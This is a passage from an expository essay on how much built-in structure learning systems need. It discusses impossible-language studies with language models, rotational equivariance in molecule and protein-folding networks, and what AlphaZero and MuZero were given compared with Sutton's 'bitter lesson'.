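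They measured how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language. English was the easiest throughout training, and random shuffling was the hardest. That second result reveals little about the model, because random shuffling destroys information and would make prediction harder for any learner. Reversal is a fairer test. For two words *a* and *b*,

P(*a*) × P(*b* given *a*) = P(*b*) × P(*a* given *b*)

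so the probability of a whole sentence is the same whether we predict it forwards or backwards. An ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions, and the same goes for any scheme that we can undo. If a model does worse on reversed English, the difference must come from how the model learns.

Kallini and colleagues found such differences, but some were small. Models learned the reversed languages almost as well as their English control, and the gap was even smaller for the versions with the moved ending. A finer test showed that models predicted the ending best when it came right after the verb, although they also learned to expect it four words later. The researchers attribute English's advantage to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together.

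The replies disagree about what this means:

- Bowers and Mitchell, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), emphasise that the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who were coauthors of the original study, answer that every one was harder. Both statements are true, and the original claim that models can't tell the difference at all is too strong.
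- Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects that the most important comparison has a confound. "Constituency" means the grouping of words into phrases. Putting an ending right after the verb doesn't require phrases any more than putting it four words later does, so a preference for the nearer position is not a preference for phrase structure.
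- *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary, because nobody knows what the space of impossible languages contains.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports much larger differences. At the end of training, prediction error was 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed English. But the researchers trained only one model on each language, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

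Hunter's objection seems the most damaging, because Chomsky's argument is about phrases. A learner could prefer nearby words and still choose the word-order rule for questions.

Humans may also be able to learn impossible languages. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules from foreign languages and invented rules that did not depend on phrases. According to Futrell and Mahowald, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Nativists can reply that people learned the two versions in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism* explains that the real rules activated Broca's area, a region associated with language, while the invented ones relied on areas used for general problem-solving. But adults have had years of practice with language,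 so that specialisation might itself be learned.

### A bias that helps with language

To answer Chomsky's charge about impossible languages, empiricists want models to learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. But a model that does so must have some bias in favour of human-like languages. This makes it harder to answer the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, for which empiricists want models that start without the biases nativists attribute to children.

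Empiricists can hold both positions if the bias is general. Information locality is a good candidate, since things that occur close together in time also tend to be related in music and video. A learner with such a bias would still count as empiricist by the domain test. Transformers complicate this, because engineers designed their attention mechanism, which can link distant words, with language in mind, even though it also works on images.

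The test is harder to apply to a preference for nested phrases because, as Warstadt and Bowman point out, people also organise music and categories into hierarchies. Chomsky later suggested that the main innate ability behind language is Merge, an operation that joins two items into a unit which can be joined to others. He also suggested that Merge evolved mostly for abstract thought. If so, premise 6 is doubtful even on his own account. Warstadt and Bowman think that whether Merge counts as specific to language is largely a matter of terminology. They would rather ask how strongly a learner favours the structures that languages have.

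Piantadosi draws a much stronger conclusion from the models' success. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) quotes his claim that they undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He also considers them the best available theory of language, because they predict it better than any grammar linguists have written. Both conclusions go too far. The models refute the claim that no statistical learner could acquire grammar in principle, but not the claim that children could not acquire it from what they hear. And a theory can predict sentences well without explaining why languages have islands.

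Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in describing grammar as a system of rules that generates sentences, have other replies. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that networks offer a way to assess what the evidence supports, and that this assessment had always been a weak point of Chomsky's argument. They also found that models missed some exceptions to the rules about islands. "Which letter did Ann burn without reading?" is one such exception, because "without reading" would normally block a question about what was read. If a good general learner can't learn these exceptions from the data, children may need more than the data. But by Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, this follows only if the model had every other advantage that children have.

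Dupre doubts that models and people acquire the same grammar. What people write reflects their beliefs, intentions and slips as well as their grammar, so the most compact summary of their writing needn't represent the grammar separately. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues go further and call models useless for linguistics, because models work with the probabilities of word strings while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn grammar from a stream of sound. This answers Bolhuis and colleagues but leaves Dupre's doubt open, since a model could represent phrases and still organise them differently from a person.

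Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models widen the range of innate biases we might look for in humans. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have mostly looked for strict limits on which grammars a child can consider. Large networks can represent an enormous range of patterns but learn some more easily than others, and a child's starting state might work the same way. Futrell and Mahowald allow that some of a child's learning preferences could be innate and specific to language, so a nativist could accept much of their view.

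Yang and colleagues' last experiment gives this some support. They added different biases to small models trained on 10 million words. One model, guided by diagrams of sentence structure, improved on questions and reflexives. Another was trained on nested brackets before English and gave more weight to recent words at first, and it improved on islands. No single bias helped with everything, and none consistently closed the gap with children. Children may therefore rely on several biases at once, or on one that nobody has yet built into a model. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) uses another method, meta-learning, to instil language biases.

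## Rotation and position: image, molecule and protein models

People who build models of molecules know one useful bias exactly from physics, whereas nobody knows which bias would let a small language model learn grammar as easily as a child does. When a molecule rotates, the forces inside it rotate with it. A designer can build this relation into a network or leave the network to learn it, and researchers have measured the drawbacks of each choice unusually carefully.

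### Turning a molecule

Put one atom at the point (0, 0) and another at (1, 0), slightly too far apart, so that they attract each other. Suppose the force on the first atom is (2, 0), which points right, towards the second. A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves any point (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). The second atom moves to (0, 1), directly above the first, and the force on the first has to become (0, 2), which points up. A network whose predictions always behave like this is equivariant to rotation:

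f(*g*·*x*) = *g*·f(*x*)

Here *x* is the molecule, *g* is the rotation and f is the network. Rotating the molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same answer as predicting the forces and then rotating them. The molecule's energy is a single number that should stay the same whichever way the molecule faces, and this special case is called invariance.

An ordinary network receives only the coordinates. If it has trained only on horizontal pairs of atoms, nothing stops it from predicting (2, 0) for the upright pair too, which would push the first atom sideways into empty space. There are three main ways to prevent this:

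- Build the symmetry into the architecture. Let *r* be the arrow from one atom to the other and *d* its length, and have the network compute the force as s(*d*)·*r*, where s is a function that it learns. Rotation leaves *d* unchanged and turns *r*, so the force turns correctly whatever the weights are, even before training.
- Train on rotated copies, which is a form of data augmentation. The training program turns each molecule by a random angle, along with its correct forces. The network then learns the symmetry, though only approximately.
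- Add a penalty. The training error gets an extra term that grows when the network handles rotated molecules inconsistently.

The architecture and the penalty are part of the model's starting state, while rotated copies, like the labelled pairs of shapes described earlier, add the designer's knowledge through the model's experience.

Rotation is an awkward case for the domain test. Rotational symmetry holds for molecules, planets and colliding blocks, but it doesn't apply to sentences and holds only partly for pictures, since turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

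### Position in a picture

Designers of image networks faced a similar choice about position decades earlier. A cat in the left corner of a picture should set off the same detectors as a cat in the right corner. Convolutional networks achieve this by sliding the same detectors across the image, an operation called convolution. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) was an early example, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten postcodes.

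In the row of pixels 0 0 5 5 5 5, a dark area meets a bright one. A detector that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0 5 0 0 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 5 5 5 and the output becomes 0 0 5 0 0. The output moves by one pixel too, so convolution is equivariant, with *g* as a shift instead of a rotation. Convolution also needs far fewer weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million weights, while a 3 × 3 detector has nine.

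For about thirty years, convolutional networks seemed to be a clear success for building in spatial relations. Then in 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into small square patches and gave them to a transformer, which had no sliding detectors and had to learn how the patches were arranged. After training on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat them. It had also learned much of the layout, as shown by the similar labels it learned for neighbouring positions.

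Soon afterwards Hugo Touvron and colleagues got comparable results from 1.3 million images by training on heavily altered copies of them, so augmentation could make up for much of the missing data. The built-in relation doesn't seem to have become a handicap, though. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on billions of images, and the networks performed about as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

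### What AlphaFold kept and dropped

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind, predicted these shapes far more accurately than its rivals in CASP14, a blind contest held in 2020. Its designers had built in a good deal:

- Alignments. The program looks up related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together over the course of evolution, they are probably in contact.
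- A table of pairs. For every two amino acids in the chain, the network keeps a list of numbers that describes how they relate.
- Triangle updates, which revise the entry for each pair by looking at a third amino acid.
- A final stage that handles rotation correctly by design.

One kind of triangle update, called triangle multiplication, has roughly this form:

update(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ a(*i*, *k*) × b(*j*, *k*)

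The symbol Σₖ means that the network adds up the products over every amino acid *k* in the chain, and a and b are features that it learns. If both equal 1 for two amino acids that are close together and 0 otherwise, the sum counts the neighbours that *i* and *j* have in common. Two amino acids with a common neighbour can't be far apart. The designers gave the network an operation that makes this fact easy to learn and use, but they didn't write in the fact itself. The operation takes a lot of computation, because a chain of 500 amino acids has 250,000 ordered pairs and therefore 125 million combinations of a pair with a third member.

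AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Its designers replaced the rotation-aware final stage with one that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. The new stage learned about rotation from randomly rotated copies of the training structures. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AlphaFold 3 team had found no benefit from equivariant architectures. The designers also cut back the processing of alignments, but they kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates. The table mostly describes how parts of the molecule relate to each other, which doesn't depend on the direction the molecule faces, so the model had to learn about rotation mainly in the final stage.

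### A plain transformer for proteins

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed the rest. The model, developed at Apple, consists of standard transformer blocks with no alignments, table of pairs, triangle updates or built-in rotation. It gets its information about the sequence from a language model trained on proteins. The results table compares the largest version, which has 3 billion weights, with earlier models. The scores measure how well a predicted shape matches the real one, and 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 contains 183 proteins, and the CASP14 subset contains 70 generally harder ones.

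| Model | Triangles and pairs | Alignments | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | yes | yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | yes | no | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | yes | no | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set and falls well behind on the harder one. But their training also differed, since AlphaFold 2 learned to give a single best answer and SimpleFold learned to generate a range of plausible shapes. AlphaFlow, which is AlphaFold 2 trained further to generate shapes in this way, scores only slightly higher than SimpleFold. ESMFlow, made from ESMFold by the same method, scores lower. So a large part of the gap may come from the training task and not from the missing triangles.

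SimpleFold learned partly from the output of networks that had triangles built in. Its largest version trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. Earlier models, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, predicted the rest. SimpleFold's success therefore shows that a plain transformer can represent what those networks encode about folding, but not that it could have learned this from the experimental structures alone.

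### Work that keeps the triangles

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, ran a more controlled comparison. They started from Boltz-1, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, and trained three versions of its main network. The first had all the usual triangle updates. The second, called Pairmixer, kept triangle multiplication but dropped triangle attention, which takes more compute. The third was a transformer that updated only the sequence, not the table of pairs.

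Pairmixer matched the full version with 34% less training time. The sequence-only transformer did worse than Pairmixer at all three model sizes when both had the same training time. On 70 antibody-target complexes, it got an acceptable result for 8%, compared with 23% for each of the others. It did slightly better than them on RNA, but that test had only 27 structures.

The researchers also examined how the trained Pairmixer used its triangles. Deleting the weakest three quarters of the entries caused almost no loss of accuracy, whereas deleting entries at random soon ruined the predictions. Accuracy also fell when they removed links between amino acids far apart in the chain. The network seems to rely on a small number of long-range relations that it must find among millions of candidates.

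This evidence supports the triangles more than SimpleFold's scores do. Both results can be right, because SimpleFold learned from millions of predicted structures, while Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues gave every version the same, much smaller training budget.

As of late 2026, researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that triangle updates require. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum over third members with a kind of convolution along the chain. For a chain of length *L*, the number of steps grows roughly as *L*² log *L* instead of *L*³. On chains of up to 2,048 amino acids, the new operation trained 2.8 times as fast on average as an optimised version of triangle attention. It preserves only part of the three-way structure, though the paper describes it as preserving that structure. To update the pair (*i*, *j*), it uses the network's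 representation of the pair (*i*, *k*), but for *j* and *k* it uses only how far apart they are in the chain. The paper also mentions La-Proteina, a protein-design model whose makers left out triangle updates to save computation but found that adding triangle multiplication improved its designs.

### A better constant or a better exponent

AlphaFold 3 persuaded many researchers that building in rotation wasn't worth the trouble. That would fit Sutton's "bitter lesson", but a single successful model can't show how well an equivariant one would have done with the same resources. Scaling studies address this by training many networks of different sizes and recording how the error falls as computation increases. The results usually follow a power law:

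L(*C*) = *F* · *C*^(−*γ*)

*L* is the error on new examples, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *F* and *γ* are numbers fitted to the results. If *γ* is 0.25, then 16 times as much computation halves the error, because 16^0.25 = 2. A design that halves *F* also halves the error, so it needs only a sixteenth of the computation to reach any given error. A design with a larger *γ* gains more from every increase in computation, so it will eventually have the lower error even if it starts out behind, provided that the law continues to hold.

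Brehmer and colleagues measured both numbers for a task in which a network predicts where three to ten solid objects will be a moment later as they fall and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with a similar one that builds in rotation, reflection and shifts of position. Objects in a scene turned on its side still fall downwards, which seems to break the symmetry, so they gave the network the direction of gravity and rotated it along with the scene. The ordinary transformer also had some structure built in, because both networks were designed to move each object as a rigid whole, which is close to what Spelke calls cohesion.

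With practically unlimited data, the fitted laws were:

- Ordinary transformer: L = 1.03 / *C*^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

The exponents differ by less than the margin of error, so the networks differ mainly in the constant. Over the tested range, the equivariant network had about half the error for the same amount of computation. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to reach the same error.

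The researchers then fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of different training examples. With few examples, the ordinary transformer fell much further behind, but training on rotated copies removed this disadvantage when the transformer went through the data thousands of times. When it saw each example only once, rotated copies made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Rotated copies can therefore make up for a shortage of data but not of computation, since a network has to spend training steps learning from them.

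The thirteenfold saving is a count of arithmetic operations, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Training times for two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten, which might erase much of the saving in practice. The largest compute budget tested was also about a millionth of those used for the largest language models of 2024.

### Thirty-four million molecules

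Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion from a different task. They used a collection of 34 million molecules to train four kinds of network to predict energies and forces. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Network | How it represents geometry | *γ* | Computation needed to halve the error |
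|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw arrows between atoms, no symmetry built in | 0.142 | about 130 times as much |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | finer directional features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

If these exponents hold, the advantage of the last network over the first grows about sixfold each time computation increases a thousandfold. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time instead of arithmetic operations, which answers the main practical objection to Brehmer and colleagues' result.

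They also tested whether the unconstrained network could learn the symmetry in training. Adding a penalty based on five rotated copies of each molecule made training take six times as much compute and left the exponent unchanged. In another experiment, they trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network began to memorise the data and its error stopped following the power law. Adding the copies restored an exponent of about 0.14, but the gap between the network and eSEN still grew.

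Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that we shouldn't rely on a model to learn fundamental symmetries. Their results support this only in part, because the last three networks all respect rotational symmetry exactly but have very different exponents. Adding the symmetry in its simplest form raised the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Most of the improvement came from richer descriptions of angles and directions, and eSEN improved further with finer directional features. The unconstrained network was not a transformer, because plain transformers had been unstable on this task, and a better unconstrained network might have had a higher exponent.

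### When the symmetry is only approximate

A network that learns rotation from rotated copies of its training data will always give slightly different answers for different orientations. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these errors matter. They trained PET, a transformer without built-in rotational symmetry, on rotated copies and used it to predict, among other things, how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light. Its predictions scored above 0.99 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with a physics calculation.

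For the molecules with low scores, they repeated the prediction in 24 random orientations and averaged the results. Averaging removes most of the orientation error, so the scores should have risen if that error had been the problem. Only one molecule improved appreciably, from 0.89 to 0.96. The failures were mostly molecules of kinds that were rare in the training data. Predictions for these molecules did vary more with orientation, so measuring this variation could help identify predictions that may be wrong. This check wouldn't work with an exactly equivariant network, because its predictions don't vary with orientation.

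The exception was the distribution of electrons around the atoms. The orientation error for the parts of this distribution that vary most finely with direction remained at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the largest model.

Abbott and colleagues also identify a disadvantage of building the symmetry in. Equivariant networks store directional information up to a chosen level of detail, and each added level sharply increases the computation required, so designers usually use few levels. In a test on slightly disordered gold crystals, equivariant networks with too few levels failed on the finest parts of the target. PET handled these parts with a similar number of weights. An equivariant network with enough levels also succeeded, but ran more slowly than PET.

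One study of generated molecules is more favourable to building symmetry in. *ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plain transformer that generates molecules and materials, and compares it in an appendix with an equivariant version. The equivariant version had 23 million weights, against the plain model's 80 million. It reached its best performance after 249 passes through the data instead of 399, and 95.20% of its molecules were chemically valid, against 92.88%.

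But each pass of the equivariant version took about 3.5 times as much computation, so it used roughly twice as much in total. A plain version with 300 million weights, which used about as much computation per pass as the equivariant one, produced 95.19% valid molecules, though it had also trained on materials. The equivariant version couldn't learn from materials because the researchers described crystals in a format that contained no directions. It also needed rotated copies, since its architecture covered only the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron and not the angles in between.

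### What could reconcile the results

These studies all indicate that a network can learn rotation well enough for many purposes. Several of their apparent disagreements arise because they concern different resources, namely training data, the computation used in training and the computation used to run the network. Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh both found that rotated copies make up for missing data, but learning from these copies takes computation. Abbott and colleagues showed that a network trained this way can be accurate and take little computation to run, though it may still have taken more to train. A laboratory that trains a model once and uses it billions of times may reasonably accept the extra training computation.

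It is less clear whether the advantage of building in rotation grows with scale. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers and found that the one with built-in symmetry had a better constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that differed in several ways and found better exponents for those with built-in symmetry. One explanation is that exact symmetry improves the constant, while finer descriptions of geometry improve the exponent. The exponent improved only slightly from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which fits this explanation, but the tasks were too different to confirm it. A direct test would train one architecture on the same molecules with the symmetry switched on and off, and separately vary the fineness of its directional features.

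The difficulty of producing extra training examples may also explain why AlphaFold 3 dropped built-in rotation but kept the triangles. A computer can make any number of correctly rotated copies of a protein with very little computation. No similar method produces a new protein with a known shape, so a network that has to learn how distant parts of a chain constrain each other needs either more experiments or, as with SimpleFold, millions of predictions from a model that already works.

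## Board games: what AlphaZero was given

Before AlphaFold, DeepMind was best known for programs that play Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program started with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go". Marcus replied that the program as a whole had a great deal built in.

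### Learning by self-play

AlphaGo Zero combines its network with a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then explores what could follow each move, what could follow each reply, and so on. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain that it decides which move to explore next by giving each one a score:

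score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. *T* is the total number of tries across all moves, and the constant *c* controls how readily the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.2. After 100 tries, the search has tried A 69 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 19 times, with an average value of 0.4.

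- Score of A: 0.1 + 0.7 × 10 / 70 = 0.2
- Score of B: 0.4 + 0.2 × 10 / 20 = 0.5

The search therefore tries B next. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 tries per move in training. If 1,200 of them go to B, the search gives B a probability of 0.75. Training then shifts the network's weights so that its probability for B moves from 0.2 towards 0.75, and its value for the position moves towards the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. At the start the weights are random, so all the information about which moves are good comes from the results of finished games.

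After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's previous best, by 89 games to 11.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It won 28 games against the champion chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. AlphaZero was trained separately for each game, and for chess it played 44 million training games against itself.

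### Marcus's inventory

Both papers described the learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". Marcus disputed this by listing what the designers had supplied. He compared the board-game programs with one that DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves.

| Built in | Atari program | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
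|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | no | yes | yes |
| Layout of the board and pieces | no | yes | yes |
| Tree search | no | yes | yes |
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetries of the board | no | yes | no |

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out which moves are legal, what position each one leads to, and who has won when a game ends. The network's input follows the layout of the board. For chess, it includes twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side. The network applies convolution to the board as it would to a picture. Rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each one.

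DeepMind was open about all of this. Both papers list the "domain knowledge" that the programs use, including the rules and the grid. Neither list includes tree search. The AlphaGo Zero paper explains that its list covers what someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game, and the search could stay. So the researchers used "tabula rasa" to mean that the program knew nothing about the particular game beyond its rules. Marcus used the term in the stricter sense of his formula for cognition, which leaves almost everything to experience. The programs clearly aren't blank slates in that sense.

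Marcus also inferred that the extra structure partly explains why the programs play so well. He assumed that the Atari program could not have reached the same standard at Go, and suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported the failure. The assumption is plausible, though he had no direct evidence for it. But the Atari program lacked several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

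Marcus had debated a similar question with Yann LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017, two weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Marcus proposed ten things that might need to be innate in an AI system, and LeCun said that none of them needed to be. One of the ten was translational invariance, the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears, which LeCun's own convolutional networks largely build in. Marcus pointed out that LeCun had once defended convolution by arguing that good generalisation requires built-in knowledge of the task. LeCun's two positions are compatible if convolution is useful but not strictly necessary, as the image transformers described earlier suggest.

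### Removing the symmetries and the rules

Later programs lacked some of the items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero was not given Go's symmetries, because chess and shogi don't have them, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. But it had trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as its opponent. The extra games may have made up for the missing symmetries, as training on rotated copies did for models of molecules.

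Convolution isn't essential either, at least for chess. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns in the same way as AlphaZero. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its newer networks, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Marcus said he would be astonished if a Go program without convolution, or something with a similar function, could learn as well from a comparable amount of training. He may still be right, since the chess result doesn't test his claim.

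The most important item to go was the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which learns a substitute for them. It has three connected parts:

- One part turns the current board into a large set of numbers, its internal state.
- Another takes an internal state and a possible move, and outputs the next internal state.
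- The last part takes any internal state and outputs move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the second part three times. Training compares its predictions for up to five moves ahead with the search results for those positions and with the outcome of the game. The internal states needn't describe the board, so they can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions.

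MuZero still received some information from outside. Its board input had much the same format as AlphaZero's. It was given a list of the legal moves in the actual position, but not in positions inside the search, and it received the result of each finished game as −1, 0 or 1. A separate program carried out the moves and ended the game when the rules required it. The paper's claim that MuZero plays "without any knowledge of the game rules" is accurate for positions inside the search but a little too strong for the whole system.

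MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model remained as good as the exact rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built in than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. MuZero had tree search, which the earlier Atari program lacked, but it needed fewer facts about the games than AlphaZero did. Marcus was right that search would be needed, but he seems to have been wrong that more knowledge would have to be built in.

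Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributes to learning. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which estimates the future score for each action without search. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The test covers only one game, but it is better evidence for Marcus's view of search than his own comparison, because the researchers kept the network size and the amount of training the same.

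### Chess without search

Search also matters when a trained program plays. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search but 3,055 with its network alone, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the transformer on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

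The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. The table compares it with other players using ratings from the researchers' own tournament, which are not comparable with its online rating against people.

| Player | Searches while playing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
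| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but it had learned from the judgements of a search program, Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their aim in the same way. Producing the judgements took Stockfish the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. During games, when several moves would almost certainly win, the transformer tended to switch between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

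Leela's networks also learned from search, in games of self-play. These results show that a network can store much of what search finds, but not that it could have learned it without search. Ruoss and colleagues included one player that hadn't learned from a chess engine in this way, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its rating against other programs was only 1,755, and the people whose games were in its training text had presumably looked ahead when they played.

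Marcus thinks people learn to look ahead in games by combining ideas such as time, cause and other people's intentions. If so, a learner can acquire a form of tree search, which makes it less plausible that every good player needs search from the start. A nativist could still argue that the ideas being combined are innate.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws the opposite conclusion from games. Sutton argues that general methods succeed because computing power keeps getting cheaper, though researchers tend to treat the amount available as fixed. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of ever more computing power.

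The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is good evidence for Sutton's view. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it first learned from human games and also used human-designed features of the position. It lost 89 of 100 games, so the human knowledge doesn't seem to have helped in the long run.

Chess is a less clear example. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over world champion Garry Kasparov to massive search. But programs of that kind also judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped design, as Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaZero paper. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its advantage came from what it had learned from practice games generated by 5,000 specialised chips.

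Specialised design has remained useful since then. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program of its time, and Stockfish evaluates positions with a network designed for fast play. Ruoss and colleagues report that Leela's chess-adapted transformers outperform their own plain transformers of similar size while using less computation. Sutton could answer that such adaptations help only for a while, which is consistent with his lesson. But the lesson gives no date by which the general method must win, so it is hard to test.

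Sutton's advice goes well beyond games. He wants researchers to stop giving machines built-in ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to supply "only the meta-methods" that can discover such things. The studies of molecules count against this as a general rule, at least at the scales tested, because built-in rotation saved a great deal of computation.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that imitating people can't produce knowledge that people don't yet have, and that useful human data is running out. They conclude that agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards such as exam results or measurements of a material's strength. Their main example from mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs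 by people and then generated a hundred million more through practice. This example supports learning from experience, but not starting without human knowledge.

Sutton went further in a talk in July 2026. *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026) reports that he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as details of our particular world, which an agent should discover for itself from actions, observations and rewards. He admitted that nobody can yet build the design he proposes. Sutton and Silver have both since founded companies to pursue learning from experience. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026), Silver's company was valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence using the methods of the game programs.

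### General methods and facts about one game

Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered, but he explicitly asks for built-in methods of discovery. He can therefore accept the obvious reply that search and learning are themselves built in, since DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search.

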